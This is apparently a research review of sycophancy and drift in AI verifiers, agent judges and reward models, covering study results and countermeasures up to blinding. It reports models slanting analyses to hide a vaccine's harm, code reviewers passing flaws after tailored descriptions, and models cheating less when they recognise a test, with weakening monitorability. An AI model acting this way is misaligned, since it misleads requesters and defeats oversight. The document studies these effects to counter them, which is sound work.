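Claude Opus 4.8 adjusted the vaccine data in two-thirds of runs when doing so hid the harm, and never when it would have made the vaccine look dangerous. Gemini and GLM reversed their choices as predicted, though Gemini's numbers are small. GPT-5.6 Sol never chose the flawed adjustment, and Yang found it often applied a fixed analytical rule regardless of the result.

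The agents' searches show the same pattern, but less clearly. In the first dataset, all four agents ran more commands after fitting the sound model when the exposure was a vaccine. In the second, three of the four ran more when it was alcohol. Some of these differences are tiny, such as 5.18 commands versus 4.98 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test doesn't fully rule out Bayesian reasoning. A surprising result is some evidence that an analysis has gone wrong, so a careful analyst would check a finding that vaccines cause throat cancer more thoroughly than a finding that alcohol does. That justifies extra checks and lower confidence, but it doesn't justify adjusting for later events. Yang calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right.

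GLM's figures also suggest drift in the verdict. It chose the flawed adjustment in 72% of the vaccine runs, leaving 28% without it, but found harm in only 12%. It must therefore have rejected a harmful effect in at least 16% of the runs (8 of 50) without using the adjustment to hide it.

Clearer guidance helped GLM but didn't remove the gap. When the prompt said the question was about the exposure's total effect, the agent found harm in 28% of the vaccine runs. When the prompt also labelled the two variables as measured after the exposure, the figure rose to 46%.

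These results make it harder to interpret the experiments that tell an agent what someone believes or wants. Even without such a cue, an agent's verdict may already lean toward what the agent expects, so a requester who shares that expectation may get the wanted verdict without any measurable drift.

### Why a correct analysis can still mislead

Checking the code shows whether the reported estimate follows from the chosen method, but not whether the agent would have chosen the same method if the result had pointed the other way. Miao and colleagues gave reviewers a summary of each agent's final analysis, much like the description in a published paper. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and passed those on the two sides of each question at similar rates. Human experts reviewed 40 of the analyses, and a majority passed 78%.

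These pass rates may overstate the quality of the agents' unaided work, since another agent had first corrected problems with the statistics. The human reviewers also agreed only loosely with one another. But even a perfect review of the summary would have missed the selection, because the summary didn't include the other 99 analyses.

A reviewer with the full record can do better. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that read every step of each run. It rejected 53% to 57% of the runs in which the agent was told to seek support, compared with 21% to 23% of the others. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap in verdicts between the prompts but did not close it. The agents told to seek support often searched openly for a favourable result and overclaimed, which is probably easier to catch than a slight preference for one measure of immigration over another.

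Miao and colleagues propose a statistic for the harder case. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, from agents with opposing beliefs and agents with none, and asked how unusual a reported result is among them:

*m* = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it)

One human team's strongly negative result had an *m* of 0.03, meaning only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses were as negative. If researchers had picked their analyses at random from the agents' analyses, about 5% of their results would have had an *m* below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% of all their results did, and 40% of the statistically significant ones.

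A low *m* is a reason to ask why the researchers chose an unusual analysis, but it doesn't show that they chose badly, since the best method may be one that few analysts use. The collection also includes analyses by agents with assigned beliefs, which widen the range of results and can make a slanted analysis look more ordinary than it is.

Neither the code nor *m* reveals drift in the written conclusion. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code's estimates alone would have suggested that the instruction had almost no effect. Sometimes only the tone changes. Wang describes an experiment on statistical reporting in which one framing made models unduly sceptical and the opposite framing made them overconfident. Catching this requires comparing the wording with the numbers. *Reporting Under Pressure* warns that if another model makes the comparison, the framing may affect its judgement too.

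## Whether more capable models drift less

In 2022, Perez and colleagues reported that sycophancy grew with model size. Brown and colleagues still cite this finding when they discuss their agent judges, but the models behind it are several generations old, and later work suggests the opposite. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) summarises Hong and colleagues' 2025 study of longer conversations. In that study, larger models were less sycophantic, but alignment tuning, the extra training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, increased sycophancy.

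These findings don't have to conflict. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in both size and training, so the trend from one release to the next depends on which change had the larger effect.

### Six code reviewers and four agent judges

In the security-review experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models, drifted least. A firm claim that the code was secure lowered its detection rate by only 7 points. Drift followed capability less closely among the other models, since the older Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 16 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 22. Even if capability had nothing to do with drift, the strongest of six models would drift least one time in six by chance.

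The agent judges showed no such pattern. An expert's note overturned a larger share of Claude Opus 4.7's correct verdicts than of the less capable Sonnet 4.6's. Brown and colleagues conclude that a more capable judge is not a safer one. That is hard to establish from their counts, because all four judges were right between 71% and 76% of the time without the note, and this range is too narrow to show whether better judges drift less.

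The stronger judges did fail differently. Most of the Claude judges' harmful flips were over-trust, in which the judge reached the right answer and then deferred to the note. Brown and colleagues see a possible parallel with the early finding about size, though they caution that they can't separate the effect of capability from that of model family with only four judges. Another, simpler explanation is that the shares of the three failure types add up to 100%, so a judge that seldom stops early or invents evidence will have a high share of over-trust even if it defers no more often than a weaker judge.

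Four models are too few for a statistical test of ranking. Even if drift decreased with every step up in capability, chance alone would produce that order one time in 24, or one time in 12 if the opposite order would also have counted as a finding. The usual standard for statistical significance is at most one in 20.

Adding more models would fix that problem but not the confounding. Stronger models also differ from weaker ones in their data, preference training and default reasoning settings, and any of these could change how a model responds to a cue. A test of scale has to vary model size and hold these other factors fixed.

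Comparing models from one company removes some of these differences, but the results are still mixed. Opus drifted more than Sonnet among the agent judges. In Shapira and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions much less often than Sonnet 5 did, but it also rejected most suggestions from reliable sources. In the donation bet, Claude Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 were about equally biased.

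### The same training at two sizes

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from reward models, which score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on multiple-choice questions. When a reward model scored the right answer highest, they added a user's opinion, such as "I think the answer is X", where X was a wrong answer. The harmful flip rate is how often the model then preferred the wrong answer. When a model had got a question wrong, they had the user suggest the right answer, and the helpful flip rate is how often the model switched to it.

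Each cell shows the harmful rate, then the helpful one, in per cent:

| Reward model | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (academic subjects) | PlausibleQA (general knowledge) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6B | 59.6 / 69.1 | 34.6 / 35.5 | 33.6 / 18.6 | 54.5 / 65.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8B | 25.2 / 35.3 | 21.9 / 45.2 | 19.5 / 36.9 | 36.5 / 57.0 |
| Skywork-Llama, 8B | 51.0 / 50.2 | 23.9 / 43.4 | 11.7 / 27.3 | 30.5 / 35.9 |
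| AllenAI-Llama, 8B | 75.6 / 96.3 | 50.0 / 82.6 | 26.5 / 70.1 | 55.4 / 78.0 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 86.9 / 61.1 | 55.3 / 27.8 | 58.4 / 43.9 | 68.7 / 41.2 |

The two Skywork-Qwen models come from the same family of language models and had the same reward training, but one has 0.6 billion parameters and the other 8 billion. The larger model gave up fewer right answers on all four sets of questions, and on GSM8K its harmful flip rate was less than half the smaller model's.

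The helpful rates show that the improvement differed by dataset. On GSM8K, the larger model followed users less often whether they were right or wrong, and the gap between the two rates stayed at about 10 points. On MMLU and PlausibleQA, it gave up fewer right answers and accepted more corrections, so it was better at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

Training mattered as much as size. AllenAI-Llama and Skywork-Llama both start from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but had different reward training, and their harmful flip rates on GSM8K were 75.6% and 51.0%. AllenAI-Llama even drifted more on GSM8K than the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model, although it scored higher on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models (79.8% versus 69.8%). AllenAI-Llama also accepted nearly every correction on GSM8K, so it seems to have followed the user almost regardless of who was right.

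Some of the difference between the two Skywork-Qwen models probably comes from what they know rather than how much they defer. Random guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a weak model's correct answers include lucky guesses, which almost any change to the prompt could overturn. Even when the user endorsed the right answer, the smaller model abandoned it 16% of the time and the larger one 4%, and agreement with the user can't explain those changes. Two model sizes, both far below those of the strongest current models, are also weak evidence of a trend.

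### Giving up an answer and never having one

*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that abandon an answer they can work out from models that follow the user because they have no answer. It tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 200 questions with reasoning switched off. Each model first answered without knowing the user's view. The user then pushed the same answer three times, beginning with something like "I'm actually pretty sure the answer is X". Where a question had a right answer, X was always wrong.

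These are the shares of conversations that ended with the model endorsing the user's answer, leaving out those in which it had already done so at the start:

| Kind of question | User's answer adopted |
| --- | --- |
| Known facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzle, one clue rules out the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Logic puzzle, many clues needed to rule it out | 29.7% |
| Quantities that nobody can know | 8.0% |
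| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

The puzzles come closest to measuring capability. A typical one gives a list of clues and asks, for example, which pet the Dane owns. Yang and colleagues used a constraint solver to find the fewest clues that together contradict the user's answer. For each of 12 puzzles, they wrote one question where a single clue refutes the user's answer and another where refuting it takes between 4 and 16 clues. Both questions used the same puzzle and clues, so they differed only in how much work it took to check the user's answer.

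Every model adopted the user's answer more often on the harder question, by 7 to 43 percentage points. The number of clues at which this became common differed between models. GLM-5.2 adopted the user's answer 13% of the time when a puzzle needed four clues and 67% when it needed eight. Claude Sonnet 5 stayed near zero up to eight clues, then reached 30% at twelve. A test with only four-clue puzzles would have shown little of the large gap between these two models at eight clues.

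To see whether the models were abandoning answers they knew, Yang and colleagues looked at each model's first replies to the same puzzle in the other 12 versions of the conversation. They counted the puzzle as one the model could solve if at least 80% of those replies were right, and as one it couldn't if at most 20% were. On the harder questions, models adopted the user's answer in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of those about puzzles they couldn't.

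Only the 3.5% resembles a harmful flip. A model that replaces its own wrong answer with the user's wrong answer is no less accurate, though it falsely confirms the user's answer. The experiment also can't show whether following the user was unreasonable, because the user never pushed a right answer.

If models adopt a user's answer because they can't check it, more reasoning should help. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted the user's answer in any conversation about puzzles or equations. In the earlier runs, the rates on the harder puzzle questions were 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna.

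The drop for Sonnet is smaller than it looks. With maximum reasoning, Sonnet often ran out of tokens on the largest puzzles, so those conversations are missing from the second figure. Among conversations that finished in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points, with an error range of about 1 to 17 points.

The results without reasoning also show that ability doesn't fully explain drift. Sonnet solved 70% of the harder puzzle questions on its first try and Luna only 24%, yet Luna adopted the user's answer less often. Luna was apparently more likely to keep an answer it couldn't support, which in this test was always the better choice.

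Reasoning reduced drift less where there was nothing to check. With reasoning, Sonnet's endorsement of users' personal choices fell from 44% to 25%, but Luna's stayed at around 90%. On contested policies, the eight models ranged from 0.4% for Grok 4.3 to 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Yang and colleagues attribute this range to how firmly each developer has trained its model to stay neutral. A verifier grading an essay falls between tasks with checkable answers and tasks without them, since it can check some of the essay's claims but has to use its judgement on the rest.

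Yang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict which conversations would end with the user's answer. They then removed the task, the AI model and the style of pressure one at a time to estimate how much each contributed to the prediction. The full statistical model scored 0.523 on McFadden's R², where 0 means the factors predict nothing and 1 is a perfect prediction. Removing the task lowered the score by 0.485, removing the AI model by 0.139 and removing the style of pressure by 0.009.

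That ranking depends heavily on the design. A test that combines facts almost no model concedes with personal choices most models endorse is bound to find that the task matters most. The styles of pressure were too similar to produce very different results, because the user always repeated the same answer in the same words and changed only an opening remark, which never offered real evidence. Fallacious arguments and emotional appeals did slightly worse than plain repetition. Of the cases where a model ended up adopting the user's answer, 84% had begun after the user's first push.

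Agent judges fit this account less well. They could check the work and often did, yet they still abandoned correct verdicts far more often than 3.5% of the time. One difference is that a puzzle's clues settle the answer, while inspecting a database always leaves open the possibility that the judge overlooked a requirement. The cue was also stronger, since it came from an expert and was usually in the system prompt. More capable models can check more claims, but that reduces drift only if they keep the verdicts their checks support.

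### Obvious cues and easy questions

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that users could sway the assistants they tested by expressing a wrong belief about a simple fact. When Yang and colleagues tested eight models on known facts, the plausible upper limit for adopting the user's answer was below 4% for every model, yet the same models endorsed between 39% and 99.5% of users' personal choices. An older test built on easy facts now reveals very little, because it would give all eight models a nearly perfect score.

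How often an assistant sides with the user also depends on whether the user asks for its opinion. Nogueira and colleagues had a language model play the user in five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 assistants, on 38 topics ranging from abortion to homeopathy. They counted an assistant as sycophantic on a topic if its position followed whichever side the user took. The median rate was 50% when the user stated a view and asked for the assistant's opinion, and 79% when the user only argued. Most assistants that seemed to have their own opinions when questioned directly agreed with both sides in a debate.

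Subtler cues can also succeed where crude ones fail, so a model's resistance to a blunt assertion is poor evidence of how it will handle a plausible one. The deployed code reviewers that resisted plain assertions of safety still let through 32 of 33 known flaws when Alexopoulos and colleagues tailored the pull-request descriptions. The attacker could keep revising the description until it worked, which is a much harder test than an ordinary requester poses, so this result doesn't estimate everyday drift.

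### Models that recognise the test

Newer models are also more likely to notice that someone is testing them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure Anthropic reports for its own models. An investigator examines the model's internal activity during a simulated conversation, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. The score reached the threshold in 43% of conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed as a result.

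A small experiment on cheating suggests the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into taking shortcuts. Some runs included an added line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line lowered Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

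The newer model cheated less often than the older one, by 23 points without the line and 46 points with it. If drift responds in the same way, a test that models recognise will exaggerate the improvement between versions. That is far from certain, because cheating on a task isn't the same as deferring to a requester. The result is also tentative, as peralice says. It comes from a single environment and a line chosen because it seemed likely to have the largest effect.

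An uncued control might not remove the problem, because the cue itself may reveal that the request is a test. An ordinary request to grade a proof looks like an experiment once it includes an unsupported remark about which verdict an expert reached. Shapira and colleagues varied who would see the answer, but their experiment doesn't settle this, because both versions of the prompt mentioned a score and so sounded like tests.

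Researchers could look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but that is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a summary of pre-release testing by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. A more direct approach would be to add peralice's line to both the cued and uncued requests in a drift experiment and see whether the drift shrinks.

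## Instructions and training that reduce drift

Most requesters can change a verifier's instructions but can't retrain it, while developers can do both. Either approach can reduce drift, but some countermeasures do so by making the verifier less responsive to all feedback, including correct feedback.

### Four safeguards for an agent judge

Brown and colleagues tried four ways to protect Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the expert's note that contradicted its verdict. The simplest was a one-line warning that any earlier review in the input might be unreliable or adversarial, and that the judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence. The second was a "learned skill", a short guide to careful checking that the researchers distilled from the judge's past runs. The third was a checklist that required the judge to cite specific evidence for every requirement before passing a run. The fourth was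 a second audit, without tools, that overturned any fail that didn't cite a specific observed failure.

| Countermeasure | Harmful flip rate | Helpful flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One-line warning | 5% | 12% |
| Learned checking skill | 8% | 13% |
| Forced citation of evidence | 16% | 19% |
| Second audit | 16% | 29% |

Forced citation and the audit did little to prevent harmful flips. Both are meant for a judge that hasn't gathered enough evidence, but Sonnet usually found the right evidence and then deferred to the expert anyway. The warning targeted that deference. Some of the 5% that remained may be random change.

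Brown and colleagues stress that the countermeasures often removed more helpful flips than harmful ones. The warning reduced helpful flips by 18 percentage points and harmful flips by 13, but it prevented a larger share of the harmful flips (72%, compared with 60% of the helpful ones).

Whether the warning is worth using depends on how reliable the reviewers are. Sonnet was right about 75% of the time without a note. By the same break-even reasoning as for the agent judges, the warning improves accuracy only if reviewers are right less than about 68% of the time. If they are right 80% of the time, their notes would raise Sonnet's accuracy by about 3.3 points without the warning and 1.7 points with it. (This assumes that the warning changes nothing when the reviewer and the judge agree.)

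Brown and colleagues wrote the warning and the checking skill knowing that the judge would face an authority's verdict, so they treat the results as an optimistic bound. The warning also gave the judge a reason to distrust the note by suggesting that it might be adversarial. A judge that follows such a warning is still deferring to someone, in this case whoever wrote the system prompt, so an unfounded warning might make it distrust a good reviewer just as much.

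A warning was less reliable when Kapetanovic and colleagues left earlier results in the metadata. It kept those results from influencing GPT-4.1's labels, but not its scores.

### Telling the model not to accommodate the user

Liu and colleagues added an instruction to their Chinese fact-checking prompts telling the models not to accommodate the user's view unless the claim was factually true. The table shows the percentage of right answers without and with the instruction, and the gap in accuracy between users who were right and users who were wrong. A model that ignored the content of the user's belief would have a gap of zero.

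| Model | User wrong | User right | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Plus | 51.7 → 54.4 | 57.0 → 55.9 | 5.3 → 1.5 |
| Qwen-Plus, reasoning | 56.1 → 63.3 | 71.0 → 64.4 | 14.9 → 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.4 → 47.3 | 48.1 → 44.8 | 0.7 → −2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 54.8 → 51.6 | 63.9 → 57.2 | 9.1 → 5.6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 42.1 → 37.8 | 52.7 → 42.5 | 10.6 → 4.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, reasoning | 63.0 → 58.5 | 73.1 → 69.5 | 10.1 → 11.0 |

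The instruction worked very well for Qwen with reasoning, whose accuracy was about 64% whatever the user believed, slightly above the 61% it had reached when the prompt included no belief. For Doubao with reasoning, the instruction lowered accuracy and left the gap about the same.

DeepSeek and Doubao responded partly by answering "Uncertain" more often. When the user was wrong, Doubao without reasoning gave that answer 50.0% of the time with the instruction and 36.3% without it. Its wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 12.3%, about the same as when the prompt contained no belief. This is a good result for a requester who would much rather have no verdict than a wrong one, even though accuracy also fell.

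The instruction itself may not have caused the extra uncertainty. The new prompt also defined "Uncertain" as covering low confidence, ambiguity and a lack of reliable information. And it dropped "What do you think?", a question that may have encouraged the models to commit to an answer. Adding only the definitions to the original prompt would have separated these effects.

A more specific instruction can succeed where a general one fails. In the grading experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents favoured answers labelled as the work of certain models. When given a general request to use only the columns that a fair grader would need, Claude Code no longer showed this bias, but Codex still did. Telling the agents to load only the question and answer columns removed the bias in both.

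The general instruction left each agent to decide whether the label was relevant. The specific one excluded the label from the material the agent was supposed to read, which is close to hiding it. The cue here was a model's name, and neither instruction would remove a preference the requester had stated in the prompt.

### Turning a statement into a question

Telling a model not to be sycophantic leaves the user's opinion in the prompt for the model to resist. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting the opinion as a question works better.

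They started with 40 yes/no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into ten statements that affirmed or denied the same claim. Some were plain, while others began with "I believe", "I am convinced", "The user believes" or "The user is convinced". This factorial design varies several features in combination so that researchers can estimate each one's effect.

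GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each answered all 440 versions ten times. Two language models then scored the replies for five signs of sycophancy, including flattery and excessive agreement, with total scores ranging from 0 to 15.

Replies to questions scored close to zero. The researchers estimate that replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, which would be 3.6 points on the scale, a large difference given the experiment's median score of 1. Scores were higher when the user expressed a belief than when they made a plain statement, and slightly higher still when the user was convinced. "I believe" also led to higher scores than "The user believes".

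The researchers then compared three ways to reduce the scores for statements. The estimates below are in log-odds, so a difference of *d* between two rows multiplies the odds of exceeding any given score by *e* to the power *d*.

| Treatment | Estimate | Change in the odds of a higher score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.13 | |
| Instruction to answer without being sycophantic | 0.51 | −46% |
| The same model rewrites the statement as a question, then answers | 0.16 | −62% |
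| Another model rewrites the statement and passes on only the question | −0.55 | −81% |

Rewriting the user's statement removes the user's certainty and the claim to hold the opinion personally, both of which raised the scores. It also gives the model a definite task, whereas an instruction not to be sycophantic leaves the model to work out which parts of a reply would count as sycophantic. When a separate model does the rewriting, the answering model never receives the original statement, so the original wording can't influence it directly. Only replacing "I" with "the user" worked less well than instructing the model not to be sycophantic.

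Part of the advantage may come from how the replies were scored. A question contains no position to agree with, so a reply to it can hardly be too agreeable. Rewritten prompts would benefit too if the graders compared the reply with the new question instead of the original statement.

The experiment presented each claim in an affirmative and a negative version, so the researchers could also have tested more directly whether the models' conclusions switched sides when the user did. But the reported scores average the two versions and mainly measure the manner of the reply.

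The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* used prompts with no clear, factually correct answer, as its summary acknowledges, so it measured advice and opinion rather than grading. Replacing "I think this proof is correct" with "Is this proof correct?" seems likely to help a verifier, but how much is unknown. The question also needs careful wording, because Kim, Bean and colleagues found that merely naming a wrong option in a question lowers accuracy.

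### Reasoning before the answer

Another simple instruction is to reason step by step before answering. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six older models with about 3,000 questions that have right answers and about 3,000 that don't. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others a Stanford professor did. On the questions with right answers, the suggestion was always wrong.

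The table shows how often models gave up a right answer for the suggested one, first when they answered directly and then when they reasoned:

| Model | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% → 17% | 16% → 25% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22% → 14% | 50% → 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% → 24% | 77% → 44% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 51% → 25% | 51% → 18% |
| o3-mini | 5% → 1% | 22% → 12% |
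| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 38% → 8% | 84% → 21% |

Reasoning reduced harmful flips in five of the six models, often by more than half, but increased them in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The flip rates with and without reasoning don't cover exactly the same questions, because reasoning generally helped models get more questions right before anyone made a suggestion. Some of those extra questions were probably harder ones where a suggestion could more easily change the model's answer.

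The experiment included only wrong suggestions, so it can't show whether reasoning made the models better at judging suggestions or just less likely to change their answers. Reasoning also doesn't always help a verifier that starts out unsure. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, all three models changed "Uncertain" to the user's wrong answer more often with reasoning on.

Feng and colleagues also argue that reasoning can disguise sycophancy. When models followed a wrong suggestion on a factual question, their reasoning most often supported a different answer, or none, and then abruptly switched to the suggested one at the end. Less often, it contained a false fact or a calculation error that led to the suggested answer. On questions without a right answer, models usually gave only the arguments for the suggested side.

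An abrupt switch is suspicious, and a careful reader could catch it. The factual and arithmetic errors are weaker evidence of disguise, because models also make such errors when nobody has suggested an answer. To show that the suggestion caused these errors, the researchers would need to compare them with the errors in wrong answers given without a suggestion.

Reasoning that resisted the suggestion was often no more open about it than reasoning that gave in. In three small models, when reasoning corrected an answer, it most often ignored the suggestion entirely. So when reasoning doesn't mention the suggestion, a requester can't assume either that the suggestion had no effect or that it determined the answer.

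The researchers also measured how strongly each small model's internal activity favoured the suggested answer as its reasoning progressed. The preference grew when the model ended up following the suggestion and reversed when it recovered. They conclude that sycophancy develops during reasoning and isn't fixed at the start. However, they had sorted the cases by final answer, so each group's preference had to end up on the corresponding side, which makes the result less surprising.

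### How preference training can reward agreement

Prompts have to work against habits the model learned in training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). In preference training, people or other models choose between pairs of answers, and the developer trains the assistant to produce more answers like the chosen ones. A common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a reward model on these choices and then trains the assistant to get high scores from it.

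If the people who choose between a model's answers slightly prefer those that agree with them, the reward model trained on their choices can learn to score agreement higher. Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benade and Ariel Procaccia prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) that training on those scores increases sycophancy whenever sycophantic answers are over-represented among the original model's high-scoring answers.

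A simplified calculation shows how a small bias grows. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e* to the power *k* × reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The number *k* is the strength of the training. Suppose a share *s* of the original model's answers agree with a mistaken user, and all of them score *d* higher than the rest. After training,

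share that agree = *s* × *e*^(*kd*) ÷ [*s* × *e*^(*kd*) + 1 − *s*]

If 30% of the answers agree at first and *d* is 0.5, the share rises to 41% when *k* is 1 and to 76% when *k* is 4. The second increase is larger because the training optimizes the same reward more strongly, not because the people choosing are more biased.

Shapira, Benade and Procaccia propose a constraint that keeps the trained model as close as possible to the usual RLHF result without letting it become more sycophantic than it was before that training. This would stop preference training from adding sycophancy, but it would not remove any sycophancy the model already had.

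A lot may already be there. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage in three small open models. One of their tests resembles a disputed verdict: a model answers a mathematical or medical question correctly, and the user then objects. These are the percentages of right answers that became wrong:

| Model | Text prediction only | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
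| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 (3B) | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

Preference training lowered the rate in two of the three models. Across this test and two others, which measured agreement with opinions and excessive validation, it raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. In every comparison, the fine-tuned model's score before preference training was at least 92% of its score afterward.

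The high rates of changed answers in the first column may partly reflect confusion, because models trained only to predict text follow conversations poorly. These models generally scored lower than the finished ones on the other two tests. OLMo's agreement with users' opinions rose most in its last training stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check. It rose 11.7 points in that stage, compared with 2.2 points in preference training.

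Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training probably isn't the main cause of sycophancy. That fits the three models they studied, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause in general. Much of the fine-tuning data came from stronger models that had already gone through preference training, so human preferences could have shaped that data. The three models also learned directly from the chosen and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. By the researchers' own internal measure, the chosen answers were on average more sycophantic than the rejected ones in all three model families, the bias the RLHF account predicts.

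*The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports the more common view and comes closer to testing verifiers. In one test, models grade solutions to math problems that combine images and text. In another, models are given problems that contradict themselves and should point out the contradiction. GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of these, or 70% when the researchers excluded problems beyond its ability. Those figures measure how often the model accepted a false premise, not drift in grading.

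The researchers found that RLHF amplified sycophancy in reasoning models. Sycophantic failures also increased after they applied SimPO, which trains a model directly on preferred and rejected answers. Yang and colleagues got a different result, which is understandable because the effect of preference training should depend on which answers people preferred and how sycophantic the model already was.

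### Subtracting sycophancy from a working model

Developers can also try to reduce sycophancy without retraining the whole model. One method uses a steering vector, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity when it gives sycophantic answers and when it gives non-sycophantic ones. Researchers subtract this vector from the model's internal activity while it runs. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* reports that this reduced sycophancy.

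Yang and colleagues tried it on 20 prompts in which the user held a plausible but misguided belief. Another model scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100:

| Model | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SmolLM3 | 16.8 | 23.0 | 49.5 |
| OLMo 3 | 16.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 |
| Tülu 3 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 41.8 |

In SmolLM3 and Tülu, adding sycophancy was much easier than removing it. The test had just 20 prompts, and only OLMo's decrease in sycophancy was clearly larger than chance would explain. The replies stayed coherent. Because every user in the test was misguided, the test couldn't show whether the steered models had also become less willing to agree with users who were right.

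Some earlier training methods had the same limits or didn't transfer well. In 2023, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned four models on synthetic examples in which the right answer didn't depend on the user's opinion. According to *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), this lowered sycophancy by an average of 20% on survey questions about language technology, the subject of the training examples, but didn't help with politics or philosophy.

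Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to detect sycophantic answers. They then subtracted the probe's score from the reward:

new reward = original reward − λ × sycophancy score

The constant λ sets the size of the penalty. To test the new reward, they had a model write up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems and kept the comment with the highest reward. The user had said they liked or disliked the poem, as in the feedback experiment by Sharma and colleagues. Choosing from more comments widened the gap in positivity between comments on liked and disliked poems under the original reward, but narrowed it when the penalty was added.

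This countermeasure is one of the few tested against something close to a requester's wish, in this case a user's liking for a poem. The test was favourable because a model loses little information by ignoring whether the user likes the poem. The researchers also used the modified reward only to select among finished comments. A new model trained on that reward might have found ways around the probe.

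More recent work corrects the reward model itself. Bharadwaj et al. (2026), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, retrained preference models on contrasting pairs of answers designed to counter several biases. This reduced the models' average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5%, but the average covers all the biases, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in sycophancy.

Fein and colleagues used a method similar to steering to try to remove reward models' bias toward answers that agree with the user. They found the direction in a model's internal activity that separated those answers from others, and deleted the activity along that direction. The same method reduced biases about the length and position of answers with little loss of general accuracy.

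Agreement with wrong suggestions was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce it without also reducing agreement with right suggestions or causing other problems.

A reward model is harder to correct for agreement with the user than for answer length, which it can usually ignore without losing much. When the user has suggested the right answer, the best reply agrees with them, so a correction that penalises all agreement will lower that reply's score too.

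## Hiding the requester's preference from the verifier

Blinding removes the cue before the material reaches the verifier, whereas warnings and retraining leave it in the input and rely on the verifier to give it the right weight. By definition, a perfectly blinded verifier gives the same verdicts as the uncued control, so its drift is zero. It remains unclear whether anyone can find and remove every cue, and what useful information would be lost with them.

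### The blinding procedure

Suppose a manager wants a verifier to check a code change and hopes to release it today. Blinding the verifier takes four steps:

1. List every channel that could carry the preference. The request and the system prompt are the obvious ones. Others are the author's description, the commit messages, comments in the code, file names, scores from earlier rounds, the conversation so far, and a rubric written with one failure in mind.
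2. Remove or neutralise each cue. The manager's hope can simply go. A description such as "safely moves the login check to the server" contains a fact the reviewer may need, so it becomes "moves the login check to the server".
3. Ask for a verdict with reasons and a confidence level, and save it where later steps can't overwrite it.
4. Reveal any context that might be relevant, ask whether the verdict changes, and record the new verdict and the reason beside the original.

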